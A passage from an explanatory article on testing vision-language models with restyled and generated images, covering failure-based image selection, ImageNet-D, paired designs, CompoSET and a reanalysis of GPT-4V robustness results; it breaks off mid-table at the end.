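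People remain the best judges, and using them is practical for a test of moderate size. Lan and colleagues estimate 1.5 to 2.9 hours of human work for every 100 finished cases in one of their test sets, plus $43 to $55 in fees for the AI models that write, draw and screen the cases.

### Selecting images by another model's failures

Restyled images are often too easy for a test because most models name most objects correctly. To make the test harder, researchers often keep only the images that a screening model gets wrong. Han and colleagues did this with CLIP in their 2023 study of GPT-4V, so CLIP necessarily scores zero on their CLIP-failure sets.

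The effect on other models depends on how much their errors overlap with the screening model's. For example, if the screening model is 80% accurate on 10,000 images, the 2,000 images it gets wrong are kept. A second model, also 80% accurate on the full set, is then tested on those 2,000.

| Images | Screening model | Second model, independent errors | Second model, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
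| All 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The 2,000 kept | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| The 8,000 discarded | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |

If the errors are independent, the second model gets 1,600 of the 2,000 right, so the selection has not made the test harder for it. If it shares half of the screening model's errors, it gets 1,000 right. All of these models are equally accurate on the full set, but a reader who saw only the middle row might wrongly conclude that the second model was far more robust than the first, or that it had fallen from 80% to 50% under a difficult shift.

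Two models are unlikely to make independent errors in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and accurate models agreed more than weak ones. This rate is a different quantity from the share of errors in the table, and the data are not about restyled images, but it still seems unwise to assume that a second model will fail independently of the first.

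In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied selection on language tasks, using 18 screening models. On one task, deciding how two sentences relate logically, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After selection with one of the strongest screening models, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed a good deal depending on the screening model, and scores fell most for models built on the same base as the screening model.

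Keeping only the images that a screening model gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels, because a model usually "fails" on an image whose label is wrong. With 10,000 edited images, r = 0.90, and the accuracies used earlier (85% on valid images and 5% on the rest), the screening model makes 1,350 errors on the 9,000 valid images and 950 on the 1,000 invalid ones. Of the 2,300 images kept, 41% have a wrong label, compared with 10% before selection.

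Real tests show similar proportions. Lan and colleagues estimate that of every 50 candidates that pass their screening model, 30 are fine, 10 need a repair and 10 must be discarded. *DatBench* (2026) examined questions that every model in its evaluation had answered wrongly. A judging model removed those it found ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution: 335 of 693 in a chart set, 131 of 342 in a diagram set and 234 of 608 in a mathematics set. The judge was itself a vision-language model, so these counts are rough, but they suggest that a third to a half of the "hardest" items can be faulty. Phang and colleagues likewise found that selection favoured items whose labels people disagreed about. A human check is therefore even more necessary after selection than before it.

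Checking the labels removes the bad ones but not the selection effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model used to screen images for the SABRE test set, scored 22.3% on the finished test. It presumably scored above zero because reviewers repaired images and corrected answers after the screening. Five other models, which took no part in the selection, scored between 17.8% and 31.3%, so they also failed most of the test. But without scores on the unselected candidates, it is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the subject matter and how much from the screening.

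### ImageNet-D

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind ControlNet, used this method to build *ImageNet-D*, a well-known test. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion from text prompts alone, without source photographs or conditioning images, and labelled each image with the object named in its prompt.

They took 113 object categories and combined each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using one prompt pattern for each kind of variation:

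- "A backpack in the wheat field" for backgrounds
- "A knitted backpack" for textures
- "A backpack made of leather" for materials

This gives 61,811 combinations, many of them odd, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Even so, the images were easy. CLIP ViT-L/14, the largest type of CLIP model tested, scored 95.8% on the backgrounds, 94.0% on the textures and 93.8% on the materials, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet's real photographs.

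To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that all of their screening models got wrong. They tried between one and eight screening models. Each added model lowered the scores of models outside the group, but by less after the fourth, so they used four. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same model at 336 pixels, and ResNet-50), and the fourth was a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

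Graduate students checked the surviving images first. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered whether they could recognise the named object in each image and whether the thing shown could serve as that object. A yes to either question was enough. That standard is reasonable for a chair made of an unlikely material, but both questions included the object's name, so the workers knew it before they answered.

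Ten workers judged each image, in batches of up to 20. Every batch contained hidden attention checks: one clear example of the object, one picture of something else, and two images that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 batches, with 91% agreement. The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

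Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not one of the screening models, lost 46.05 points. LLaVA lost 29.67 points, and MiniGPT-4, another open vision-language model from 2023, lost 16.81. Ordinary image classifiers did even worse, with a ResNet-101 losing 55.02 points.

The vision-language models' drops in accuracy can't be compared directly with CLIP's, because Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 to choose between only two names, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked most likely. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA scored 49.65% on ImageNet-D. If a model recognises a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k equals twice the accuracy minus one. By this measure, the share MiniGPT-4 recognised fell from 78% on the ImageNet photographs to 44% on ImageNet-D, twice the published drop, and LLaVA's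 share fell from 59% to about zero.

Guessing alone does not explain LLaVA's score of 36.3% on the images with unusual materials. That is well below chance, so LLaVA must often have preferred the wrong name. This fits how the question was built, because LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, also helped select the images and supplied the wrong option. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of that encoder, which was also a screening model, but it lost only 17.13 points, about as much as MiniGPT-4. Sharing an encoder with a screening model may therefore lower a model's score, but it does not determine the score.

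### How much of the drop selection could explain

Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ImageNet itself, though for a different purpose, keeping the ordinary photographs that all the screening models got wrong. These photographs contain no generated backgrounds, textures or materials, so any drop in accuracy comes from selection.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | Selected ImageNet photographs | Drop |
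|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.90% | 46.05 | 11.09% | 56.86 |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% | 29.67 | 41.43% | 37.89 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 16.81 | 65.22% | 23.55 |

For all three models, selecting real photographs produced a larger drop than the full ImageNet-D did. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that generated images are about as good as real ones for finding failures that carry over to new models. It also means that selection can produce drops this large without any unusual content, so the published drops cannot be used to measure how much strange backgrounds and materials hurt recognition.

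The comparison is not exact. ImageNet contains some wrong labels, which the selection would have gathered, while people checked ImageNet-D. With equally clean labels, the drop on the selected photographs would probably be smaller. The two pools also differed in difficulty before selection. Still, the only score on unselected images supports the same conclusion. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored about 20 points higher on the full pool of generated images than on ImageNet, so that model showed no drop before selection.

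Zhang and colleagues tested four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more robust to noise and blur, and none of them helped on ImageNet-D. Scores stayed between 8.8% and 10.1%, against 10.2% for the plain version. But a ResNet-50 was one of the models used to select the images, so the selection partly accounts for the low scores for that design and could hide an improvement.

ImageNet-D provides almost 5,000 pictures in which people recognise an object, such as a spatula, and many models do not, which makes it useful for studying errors. To estimate how often such errors occur, a researcher would need the models' scores on a random sample of the full pool, with the same human check. Publishing those scores beside the scores on the selected images takes little work and removes most of the ambiguity.

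### Comparing each image with its own original

ImageNet-D compares generated images with unrelated photographs. An edited image can be compared with its own original, which lets a test detect a smaller effect with the same number of images. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both took the same exam, the 10-point difference is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

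The same reasoning applies to one model and two versions of an image. Some photographs are difficult in any style, for instance because the kettle is tiny or half hidden. With two separate samples, one may contain more of these by chance. With pairs, each difficult photograph appears on both sides and largely cancels out. In symbols, the variance of the difference for a single pair is

Var(s − s′) = Var(s) + Var(s′) − 2 · Cov(s, s′)

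The covariance is positive when the model tends to get both versions right or both wrong. For separate samples it is zero.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs with these results:

| | Edited image right | Edited image wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 750 | 100 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 130 |

Accuracy is 85% on the originals and 77% on the edited images, so D is 8 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 images would give a standard error of 1.75 points for the difference and a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.4. Pairing each edited image with its original lowers the standard error to 1.07 points and narrows the interval to 5.9 to 10.1. Separate samples would need about 2.7 times as many images to match that precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction in variance "free", since researchers have usually collected the data already.

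The table separates the losses and gains that the two accuracies combine into a net change. After the edit, the model missed 100 objects it had recognised before, but it recognised 20 it had previously missed. Some of those gains may be real, perhaps because the generator drew the kettle more clearly than it appeared in the photograph. Others may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another try.

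Wang calls this prediction noise and recommends averaging several answers to each question. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the samples are separate, and by about 8 if they are paired. Pairing and averaging together reduce the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Pairs can also show where a model goes wrong. In one part of SABRE, the editor replaces an expected object with an unexpected one, for example swapping a roll of tape in a warehouse for a bagel. The model has to say whether each object is visible in each version, and it gets credit only if all four answers are right. GPT-5.4 spotted the new object in 82% of the edited images but correctly reported the old one's absence in only 3%. It got all four answers right in 1% of cases. Asking only about the new object would have missed this problem.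 But the scoring is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all four right only 66% of the time. Selecting cases by Gemini's failures lowers the scores here further.

### Controlled pairs in CompoSET

CompoSET, from October 2026, controls the differences between paired images more tightly than most tests. Delisle and Perona generated 80 scenes of many objects and made about 22 edited versions of each, for 1,776 pairs. Every edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin, the number of cups or which of two objects is on the left. On average, an edit changes 8% of the pixels. The figure is about 97% in earlier benchmarks that pair images of different scenes, so a model could succeed or fail on them for reasons unrelated to the intended difference.

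Even with recent tools, this control took a lot of manual work. One author reviewed all 2,287 attempted edits and discarded 511 of them, or 22.4%. Edits that added or removed an object failed most often, at 41%. In a later audit of 300 pairs, a model flagged possible unintended changes and a person checked each flag. This audit found a remaining error rate of 0.67%. Because only one person did the original review, agreement between reviewers can't be measured.

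Each test item consists of two images and two captions, for example "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". A model like CLIP gives a similarity score to each of the four combinations, and it passes if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. With random scores, the chance of passing is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Delisle and Perona tested 22 models of this type, and all scored below chance. The best, Google's SigLIP-2, reached 13.9%, although it scored 49.5% on an older benchmark that uses the same scoring rule but doesn't match the scenes in each pair of images.

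A model can score below chance even when its caption scores respond to the edit. Suppose the original image scores 0.31 with "red" and 0.28 with "blue", and the edited image scores 0.30 and 0.29. Both scores moved in the right direction, but "red" still scores higher for both images, so the model fails. When two images are nearly identical, a slight general bias towards one caption can outweigh the effect of the edit. This is a problem for image search, which relies on these scores, but it does not show that the model is blind to colour.

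Models that answer in text can do better. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13%. These models chose between options instead of producing similarity scores, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

In CompoSET, a small change to the image should change the answer, but in a restyling test the answer should stay the same even if nearly every pixel changes. A restyling test can still use CompoSET's design, in which each edited image is paired with its original, a person has confirmed what changed, and several edits share one source.

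Making several edits of each source lets a researcher separate difficult scenes from difficult edits. However, twenty restyled versions of each of 100 photographs are not 2,000 independent tests, because one awkward photograph can spoil 20 items. Resampling whole scenes instead of single pairs accounts for this in the margin of error. When Delisle and Perona did this, their confidence intervals became 27% to 71% wider.

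## What the models scored on restyled images

Han and colleagues report accuracy on both the unedited and the restyled images of each dataset. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, all four models did worse on the restyled images. GPT-4V's accuracy fell the most, from 88.8% to 75.5%. On PACS and VLCS, which have only seven and five classes, accuracy was higher on the restyled images. GPT-4V returned no usable answer for a large share of the restyled images, so its published scores are less certain than they appear.

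### The set-up

Restyling was a small part of a study that covered 13 datasets of everyday, medical and molecular images. Han and colleagues presented the study as a poster at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, under the subtitle "A Preliminary Investigation". They restyled only PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, where GPT-4V had already done well. On some of the other datasets, its accuracy was already too low to fall much. For example, it got 51.3% right on Camelyon17, where the task is to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue and random guessing would get 50%.

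Most tests used 1,800 randomly chosen images per dataset, with every class represented. OpenAI's daily query limit prevented a larger sample. The models that write text had to fill in a fixed template with an answer, a confidence score and their reasoning, while CLIP chose the class that best matched the image.

Han and colleagues also built a CLIP-failure set for each restyled dataset, with 16 images for PACS, 135 for VLCS and 180 for Office-Home. CLIP missed exactly 135 of the random VLCS images, so that set probably contains all of them. It missed 501 on Office-Home, so the 180 would be a sample of those. On PACS it missed only 14 in the random sample, so at least two of the 16 must have come from elsewhere.

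The paper's section on the images altered with ControlNet does not give the type of conditioning image, the prompts or the conditioning strength, and it describes no check that the object was still in the image. These details matter for interpreting the scores. An edge map would have kept the numbers on an alarm clock's face, while a depth map would have removed them. A prompt that named the object would have made the images easier to recognize than one that named only a style. Without a label check, readers also cannot tell how many of the "wrong" answers correctly described what ControlNet had drawn.

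The paper also does not show that the restyled images came from the same pictures as the unedited sample. For VLCS they cannot match one to one, since there are 1,800 unedited images and 1,768 restyled ones. The results therefore have to be read as a comparison of two separate groups, and they cannot show how many objects a model recognised before the edit and missed after it.

### Accuracy before and after the edit

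The table gives accuracy in percent on the random samples. For GPT-4V and Gemini, it covers only the queries that returned a usable answer. The last column compares the restyled images with the unedited ones.

| Dataset | Model | Unedited | Gaussian noise | Restyled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | CLIP | 96.1 | 96.1 | 99.2 | +3.1 |
| PACS | LLaVA | 98.2 | 98.5 | 99.6 | +1.4 |
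| PACS | GPT-4V | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.9 | +2.0 |
| VLCS | CLIP | 80.8 | 79.9 | 92.4 | +11.5 |
| VLCS | LLaVA | 85.2 | 85.7 | 96.2 | +10.9 |
| VLCS | GPT-4V | 80.9 | 81.0 | 93.2 | +12.3 |
| Office-Home | CLIP | 77.8 | 74.1 | 72.2 | −5.6 |
| Office-Home | LLaVA | 70.3 | 68.3 | 61.8 | −8.4 |
| Office-Home | GPT-4V | 88.8 | 87.4 | 75.5 | −13.3 |
| Office-Home | Gemini | 92.2 | 92.1 | 79.4 | −12.8 |

On the restyled versions of the other two datasets, PACS and VLCS, Gemini scored 99.5% and 94.2%. With noise, it scored 98.9% and 84.1%.

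The drops on Office-Home are too large to be sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for each model. GPT-4V and Gemini still had the highest published scores on the restyled images, but their scores also fell the most, so how robust they look depends on whether one judges by the final score or the drop. GPT-4V's lead over CLIP shrank from 11.1 points to 3.4. GPT-4V's error rate more than doubled, from 11.2% to 24.5%, while CLIP's rose from 22.2% to 27.8%.

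Restyling may have removed the labelled object from some images, which could explain much of this pattern. Suppose 15% of the restyled Office-Home images no longer showed the labelled object, and a model still gave the old label for 5% of those. GPT-4V's score would then fall by 12.6 points, nearly all of its actual drop, even if it recognised everything else as well as before. Under the same assumptions, CLIP's score would fall by 10.9 points, about twice its actual drop. Lost objects on that scale therefore can't be the full explanation unless CLIP scored higher on the remaining images than on the originals, or gave the old label more often when the object was gone. Either is possible, but the published results don't show whether it happened.

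### Why restyling may have made PACS and VLCS easier

Accuracy rose sharply on VLCS, which is unusual under a distribution shift. LLaVA's error rate fell from 14.8% to 3.8%. Han and colleagues did not test why accuracy rose, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The simplest explanation for the higher scores is that ControlNet made the labelled object more prominent. VLCS includes photographs of whole scenes, such as a café front with chairs and tables, labelled "chair". A picture like that could easily include a person or a car, which are also possible answers. If the prompt asked for a chair, the generator would probably have drawn clear chairs and put less detail into everything else. CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V improved by similar amounts, which fits the idea that the images themselves became easier.

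Scores on PACS may have improved for a different reason. One of its four domains consists of sketches, and redrawing a sketch can add information. For example, a sketch that could be a horse or a giraffe is much easier to identify once the animal has a patterned coat. Image generators also tend to draw typical examples of a class, which are usually easy to recognise.

A different mix of classes could also raise the scores without making any single object easier to recognise. Suppose a model recognises 98% of birds, cars, dogs and people but only 60% of chairs. It would score 86.6% if chairs made up 30% of the images and 94.2% if they made up 10%. Comparing accuracy within each class, rather than overall, would remove this effect.

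Office-Home probably benefited less from these methods because its long list of categories includes similar objects, such as pen, pencil and marker, that are hard to tell apart in a rough drawing. This would also explain why the same technique helped on two datasets and hurt on the third.

### How firm the unedited scores are

The size of each change depends on the unedited score, and one of those scores is in doubt. For GPT-4V on unedited VLCS, Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.888 but also a count of 1,455 correct out of 1,799, which gives 0.809. The table above uses 0.809.

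GPT-4V's count of 1,455 correct answers is more believable than its printed accuracy of 88.8%. Han and colleagues also tested a smaller sample of 180 images, in which GPT-4V got 141 of 177 right, or 79.7%. If its true accuracy were 88.8%, it would be expected to get about 157 right, and a shortfall of 16 would be very unlikely. The count may also be wrong, because CLIP has the same count in the same column, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. With either figure, GPT-4V's published accuracy went up after restyling, by 12.3 points if the count is right and by 4.4 if the printed accuracy is.

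In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 20 datasets, including the three discussed here. (They are a different group from those behind ControlNet and ImageNet-D.) They did not restyle the images with ControlNet, but their scores on the unedited images are a useful check on those of Han and colleagues.

| Dataset | Model | Han and colleagues | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
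|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | CLIP | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| PACS | LLaVA | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | GPT-4V / GPT-4 | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | CLIP | 80.8% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | LLaVA | 85.2% | 97.5% |
| VLCS | GPT-4V / GPT-4 | 80.9% | 53.1% |
| Office-Home | CLIP | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| Office-Home | LLaVA | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Office-Home | GPT-4V / GPT-4 | 88.8% | 87.0% |

The two groups' PACS scores agree closely, and so do their Office-Home scores for LLaVA and GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 scored 92.3% on Office-Home, almost the same as the 92.2% Han and colleagues found with an earlier version. This makes it more likely that the drops on Office-Home are real, at least for the three models that write text. CLIP's score on unedited images is less certain, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of it or different captions.

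On VLCS, however, LLaVA scored 12 points higher in the later study, and GPT-4 scored 28 points lower. These differences are at least as large as the apparent gains from restyling. LLaVA's 97.5% on ordinary VLCS images in the later study is even higher than its 96.2% on the restyled ones. The gain on VLCS could therefore come partly from how the researchers chose the images or scored the answers.

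### The unanswered images

GPT-4V gave a usable answer for almost every unedited image: 1,797 of 1,800 on PACS, 1,799 on VLCS and all 1,800 on Office-Home. On the restyled images, it gave 739 usable answers on PACS, 1,176 on VLCS and 1,238 on Office-Home. Han and colleagues divided correct answers by usable answers, so non-responses did not lower its score.

There is a simple way to see how much this could matter. The lowest possible accuracy on the full set counts every unanswered image as wrong, and the highest counts every one as right. For a set of N images with c correct answers and u unanswered queries, accuracy lies between

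c / N and (c + u) / N

GPT-4V got 935 restyled Office-Home images right and left 562 unanswered. Its accuracy on all 1,800 images is therefore between 51.9% (935/1,800), if every unanswered image is counted as wrong, and 83.2% (1,497/1,800), if every one is counted as right. The table gives the lowest and highest possible accuracy for both models, assuming they were given the same images as CLIP and LLaVA, which answered for every image.

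| Dataset | Model | Right | Answered | All images | Published accuracy | Possible accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | GPT-4V | 731 | 739 | 1,800 | 98.9% | 40.6–99.6% |
| PACS | Gemini | 1,763 | 1,772 | 1,800 | 99.5% | 97.9–99.5% |
| VLCS | GPT-4V | 1,096 | 1,176 | 1,768 | 93.2% | 62.0–95.5% |
| VLCS | Gemini | 1,627 | 1,728 | 1,768 | 94.2% | 92.0–94.3% |
| Office-Home | GPT-4V | 935 | 1,238 | 1,800 | 75.5% | 51.9–83.2% |
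| Office-Home | Gemini | 1,283 | 1,615 | 1,800 | 79.4% | 71.3–81.6% |

CLIP's 72.2% on Office-Home falls inside GPT-4V's range, so the published results do not show which of the two was more accurate. To match CLIP, GPT-4V would have needed to get 364 (65%) of its 562 unanswered images right. Gemini's range also includes 72.2%, but Gemini would have needed only 16 of its 185 unanswered images to match CLIP, so it was very probably more accurate than CLIP.

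Some comparisons hold whatever the missing answers would have been. Gemini beat LLaVA on Office-Home, where even Gemini's lowest possible score is above LLaVA's 61.8%. LLaVA beat both GPT-4V and Gemini on PACS and VLCS. LLaVA's lead over GPT-4V on PACS could be as small as one image, since LLaVA got 1,793 right and GPT-4V could have got at most 1,792.

The range also sets a minimum for GPT-4V's drop on Office-Home. GPT-4V got 1,599 unedited images right and at most 1,497 restyled ones, a drop of at least 102. CLIP's drop was 101. Even on the assumption most favourable to GPT-4V, restyling reduced its accuracy about as much as CLIP's.

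These extremes are unlikely, but the reason the answers were missing matters. Han and colleagues mention usage limits, faults in the service or the network, and images so unfamiliar that the model fails to respond properly. If unfamiliar images were the main cause, GPT-4V should have failed most often on the hardest ones. Instead, it failed more often on easier ones. It left 59% of the PACS images unanswered, although it was almost always right about the rest. On the images that CLIP got wrong, which should be harder than average, it answered all 16 from PACS, 133 of 135 from VLCS and all 180 from Office-Home.

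Usage limits or service faults are therefore the more likely cause. If the failures were random, 75.5% is a fair estimate of GPT-4V's accuracy on Office-Home, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. GPT-4V would then lead CLIP by 3.4 points, plus or minus about 3.2. But if the images were queued by class or domain and the run stopped early, whole groups could be missing, and these margins would be too narrow.

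Gemini gave no answer for 193 noisy Office-Home images and 185 restyled ones, about one in ten of each. On PACS, it gave no answer for 51 noisy images and 28 restyled ones. Because the type of edit made little difference on Office-Home, something about that dataset may have caused the failures, perhaps its long list of possible answers.

LLaVA may have been scored more strictly. It sometimes wrote "None" in the answer field, and such answers presumably counted as wrong, because its random-sample totals include every image. This could matter most on Office-Home, where the long list of labels gives a model many ways to choose the wrong one, and even more ways to write something that is not on the list. Mapping off-list answers to the closest option, as Kisel and colleagues did for a later LLaVA model, might narrow LLaVA's gap to GPT-4V, though the size of the effect with 65 classes is unknown.

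### Restyling compared with noise

Gaussian noise, the other edit in the study, changed the scores of CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V on PACS and VLCS by less than one point. On Office-Home, CLIP lost 3.7 points, LLaVA 2.0, GPT-4V 1.4 and Gemini 0.1.

The models ranked differently on noisy and restyled images. CLIP's score dropped the most with noise and the least with restyling, while GPT-4V's and Gemini's scores dropped little with noise but about 13 points with restyling. Testing with noise alone would have made the newer models seem almost unaffected by changes to the image.

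Missing answers do not change this result. Even if every unanswered noisy image is counted as wrong, GPT-4V would score 86.1% on noisy images and at most 83.2% on restyled ones. Gemini's figures are 82.2% and 81.6%, a much narrower margin. LLaVA answered everything and scored 6.4 points lower on restyled images than on noisy ones. CLIP's difference was 1.9 points, which is within sampling error.

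The comparison still depends on how much noise Han and colleagues added, since enough noise would hide any object. Restyling, unlike noise, can also turn the object into something else and make its label wrong. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the extra loss.

### Scores on the images CLIP got wrong

On the CLIP-failure sets, GPT-4V had the highest score for all three restyled datasets.

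| Failure set | Edit | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Noise | 105 of 134 (78.4%) | 70 of 99 (70.7%) | 102 of 120 (85.0%) |
| PACS | Restyled | 13 of 16 (81.3%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
| VLCS | Noise | 106 of 180 (58.9%) | 100 of 176 (56.8%) | 81 of 150 (54.0%) |
| VLCS | Restyled | 98 of 135 (72.6%) | 117 of 133 (88.0%) | 97 of 126 (77.0%) |
| Office-Home | Noise | 78 of 180 (43.3%) | 132 of 167 (79.0%) | 137 of 161 (85.1%) |
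| Office-Home | Restyled | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 110 of 180 (61.1%) | 95 of 164 (57.9%) |

The PACS result for restyled images means very little, because GPT-4V got only one more of the 16 images right than LLaVA, a gap of just over 6 points. The VLCS and Office-Home results are stronger. GPT-4V beat LLaVA by at least 14 points on VLCS, even if its two missing answers count as wrong, and by 36 points on Office-Home. GPT-4V may not have beaten Gemini on Office-Home, because Gemini left 16 images unanswered and would have finished one image ahead if it had answered them all correctly.

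An earlier version of the paper, which did not include Gemini, used failure sets of 4, 14 and 188 restyled images. In that version, GPT-4V got 67 of 169 right (39.6%) on Office-Home, compared with 61.1% in the later one. LLaVA's score rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%, and the results on the random samples stayed the same. GPT-4V's 21-point rise is too large to be chance with sets of this size. The images or the model behind OpenAI's service may have changed, or the researchers may have handled the model's answers differently.

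The medical and molecular datasets show how misleading scores on the images CLIP misclassified can be. On Camelyon17, GPT-4V was right about half the time on random images but got 157 out of 157 right on CLIP's failures. On a dataset that asks whether a molecule is active or inactive, GPT-4V got 48.8% right on random images and 100 out of 100 on CLIP's failures, while LLaVA got only 1 of those 100 right.

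The most likely explanation is that CLIP gave almost every image the same label. If it always answered "normal", it would be wrong only on tumours, so its failure set would contain nothing else. A model that always answered "tumour" would then score 100% on that set without being able to distinguish tumours from normal images. The restyled sets have seven, five or 65 options, so this bias is much less likely to produce a perfect score, but it can still raise or lower a result.

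A failure set also leaves out the images that CLIP got right and GPT-4V missed. The published figures for restyled Office-Home allow a rough estimate of how many there were. CLIP missed 27.8% of the random images, and GPT-4V got 61.1% of a sample of CLIP's misses right, which gives GPT-4V a gain of 17.0 percentage points. Its overall lead was only 3.4 points, so it must have lost 13.6 points on the images that CLIP got right, which means it missed about 19% of them. The same calculation gives 8% for the unedited images.

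If the researchers had instead selected the images that GPT-4V got wrong, GPT-4V would have scored zero and CLIP about 56%. All these estimates assume that the unanswered images were as hard as the answered ones. They show that the two models often failed on different images, which a set of only one model's errors cannot show.

### How well the paper's conclusions hold up

In the random samples, GPT-4V did not have the highest accuracy on any of the three noisy or three restyled datasets. LLaVA scored higher on restyled PACS and VLCS, and Gemini had the higher published score on Office-Home. GPT-4V had the lowest accuracy on restyled PACS, although all four models were within a point of each other. These results do not support Han and colleagues' claim that GPT-4V "consistently surpassed other methods" on the altered images, which they take as evidence of robust generalisation.

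The conclusion has more support on the restyled CLIP-failure sets, especially in the comparison with LLaVA, but it does not extend to the noisy sets. According to the text, GPT-4V consistently beat LLaVA on noisy PACS and VLCS, but LLaVA has the higher accuracy on both in the table. LLaVA's accuracy on noisy Office-Home is 35.7% in the text and 43.3% in the table, and GPT-4V scored far higher than either figure.

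They also describe GPT-4V's 75.5% on restyled Office-Home as remarkable. That is a good score for a question with 65 options, but it was 13 points below GPT-4V's score on the unedited images and only slightly above that of a much smaller CLIP model. The result suggests that GPT-4V could still recognise most of the objects, but it is weaker evidence that the restyling had little effect on the model.

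Another claim is that GPT-4V gave higher and better justified confidence scores than LLaVA. The examples do show higher scores, but high scores are justified only if the answers tend to be correct. Among six restyled images that Han and colleagues display, GPT-4V was right about four, with scores of 0.95 or 1, and wrong about two, both with scores of 0.95. Six selected examples can't show how often GPT-4V was wrong at high confidence. Measuring that would require grouping all its answers by confidence score and checking each group's accuracy. Scores of 0.95, for example, would be justified if about 95% of those answers were correct.

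Han and colleagues suggest that the models may have scored high on restyled PACS and VLCS because they had seen these images in training. The newly generated images cannot have been in the training data, but the originals may well have been. VLCS dates from 2013 and PACS from 2017, and Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the models had trained on these domains. A model trained on a photograph might more easily recognize a restyled version with the same outline. But Office-Home has also been public since 2017, and all four models lost accuracy on it, so exposure to the originals does not by itself explain why the other two datasets became easier.

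## What the errors look like and where they arise

In the random sample of restyled Office-Home images, GPT-4V gave 303 wrong answers and LLaVA gave 687. Han and colleagues print five restyled Office-Home images and one from PACS, each with both models' full answers. These six examples are too few to explain all the errors, but they show several ways a model can miss a label, some of which have little to do with poor vision.

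### Six restyled images

| Correct label | GPT-4V's answer | Confidence | LLaVA's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (PACS) | dog | 1.00 | dog | none given |
| Calendar | calendar | 0.95 | calendar | 0.90 |
| Post-it notes | Post-it notes | 0.95 | Post-it notes | 0.80 |
| TV | printer | 0.95 | Post-it notes | 0.80 |
| Marker | push pin | 0.95 | marker | 0.80 |
| Clipboard | clipboard | 1.00 | Post-it notes | 0.80 |

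(The paper swaps the captions of the dog and calendar pictures, so the table follows the answers printed beside each picture.)

Both models got the first three right even though each picture contained something that might have misled them. LLaVA described the dog's fur as blue and white. It also identified a clock on the calendar, and "alarm clock" was one of the options. GPT-4V described the Post-it notes as forming shapes like windows and doors.

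Both models failed on the TV picture, which Han and colleagues describe as a television showing complex content. GPT-4V described a large shelving unit and identified an item in its top left section as a printer, citing paper trays and what looked like control buttons. LLaVA described a display of various items, including Post-it notes. The edit may be partly responsible for these errors. An edge map doesn't distinguish the outline of a television from the lines of whatever is on its screen, so ControlNet could have turned the screen's contents into real shelves. In that case "TV" was no longer a fair label, and "shelf", which is also on the Office-Home list, might have been better.

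For the marker, GPT-4V answered "push pin", although its reasoning was mostly about two pens lying next to the push pins. LLaVA answered "marker" without describing one. It listed a palette and a paintbrush and added that markers are common in artistic projects. This looks like a guess from the setting, but it counts as correct in the accuracy score.

GPT-4V identified the clipboard by its metal clip. LLaVA interpreted the image as a collage and named one item in it, a Post-it note. LLaVA gave that answer for three of the five Office-Home pictures and was right about one. It may tend to choose "Post-it notes" for busy images, which could explain the correct answer too.

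### Types of error

These cases suggest four types of error, all of which also occur on unedited images. The unedited examples in the table come from Han and colleagues and from *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the 15-model comparison used above to check the unedited scores.

| Type of error | Restyled image | Unedited image |
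|---|---|---|
| The model names a secondary object | GPT-4V answers "push pin" for a marker | GPT-4V answers "person" for a giant flamingo with someone standing under it |
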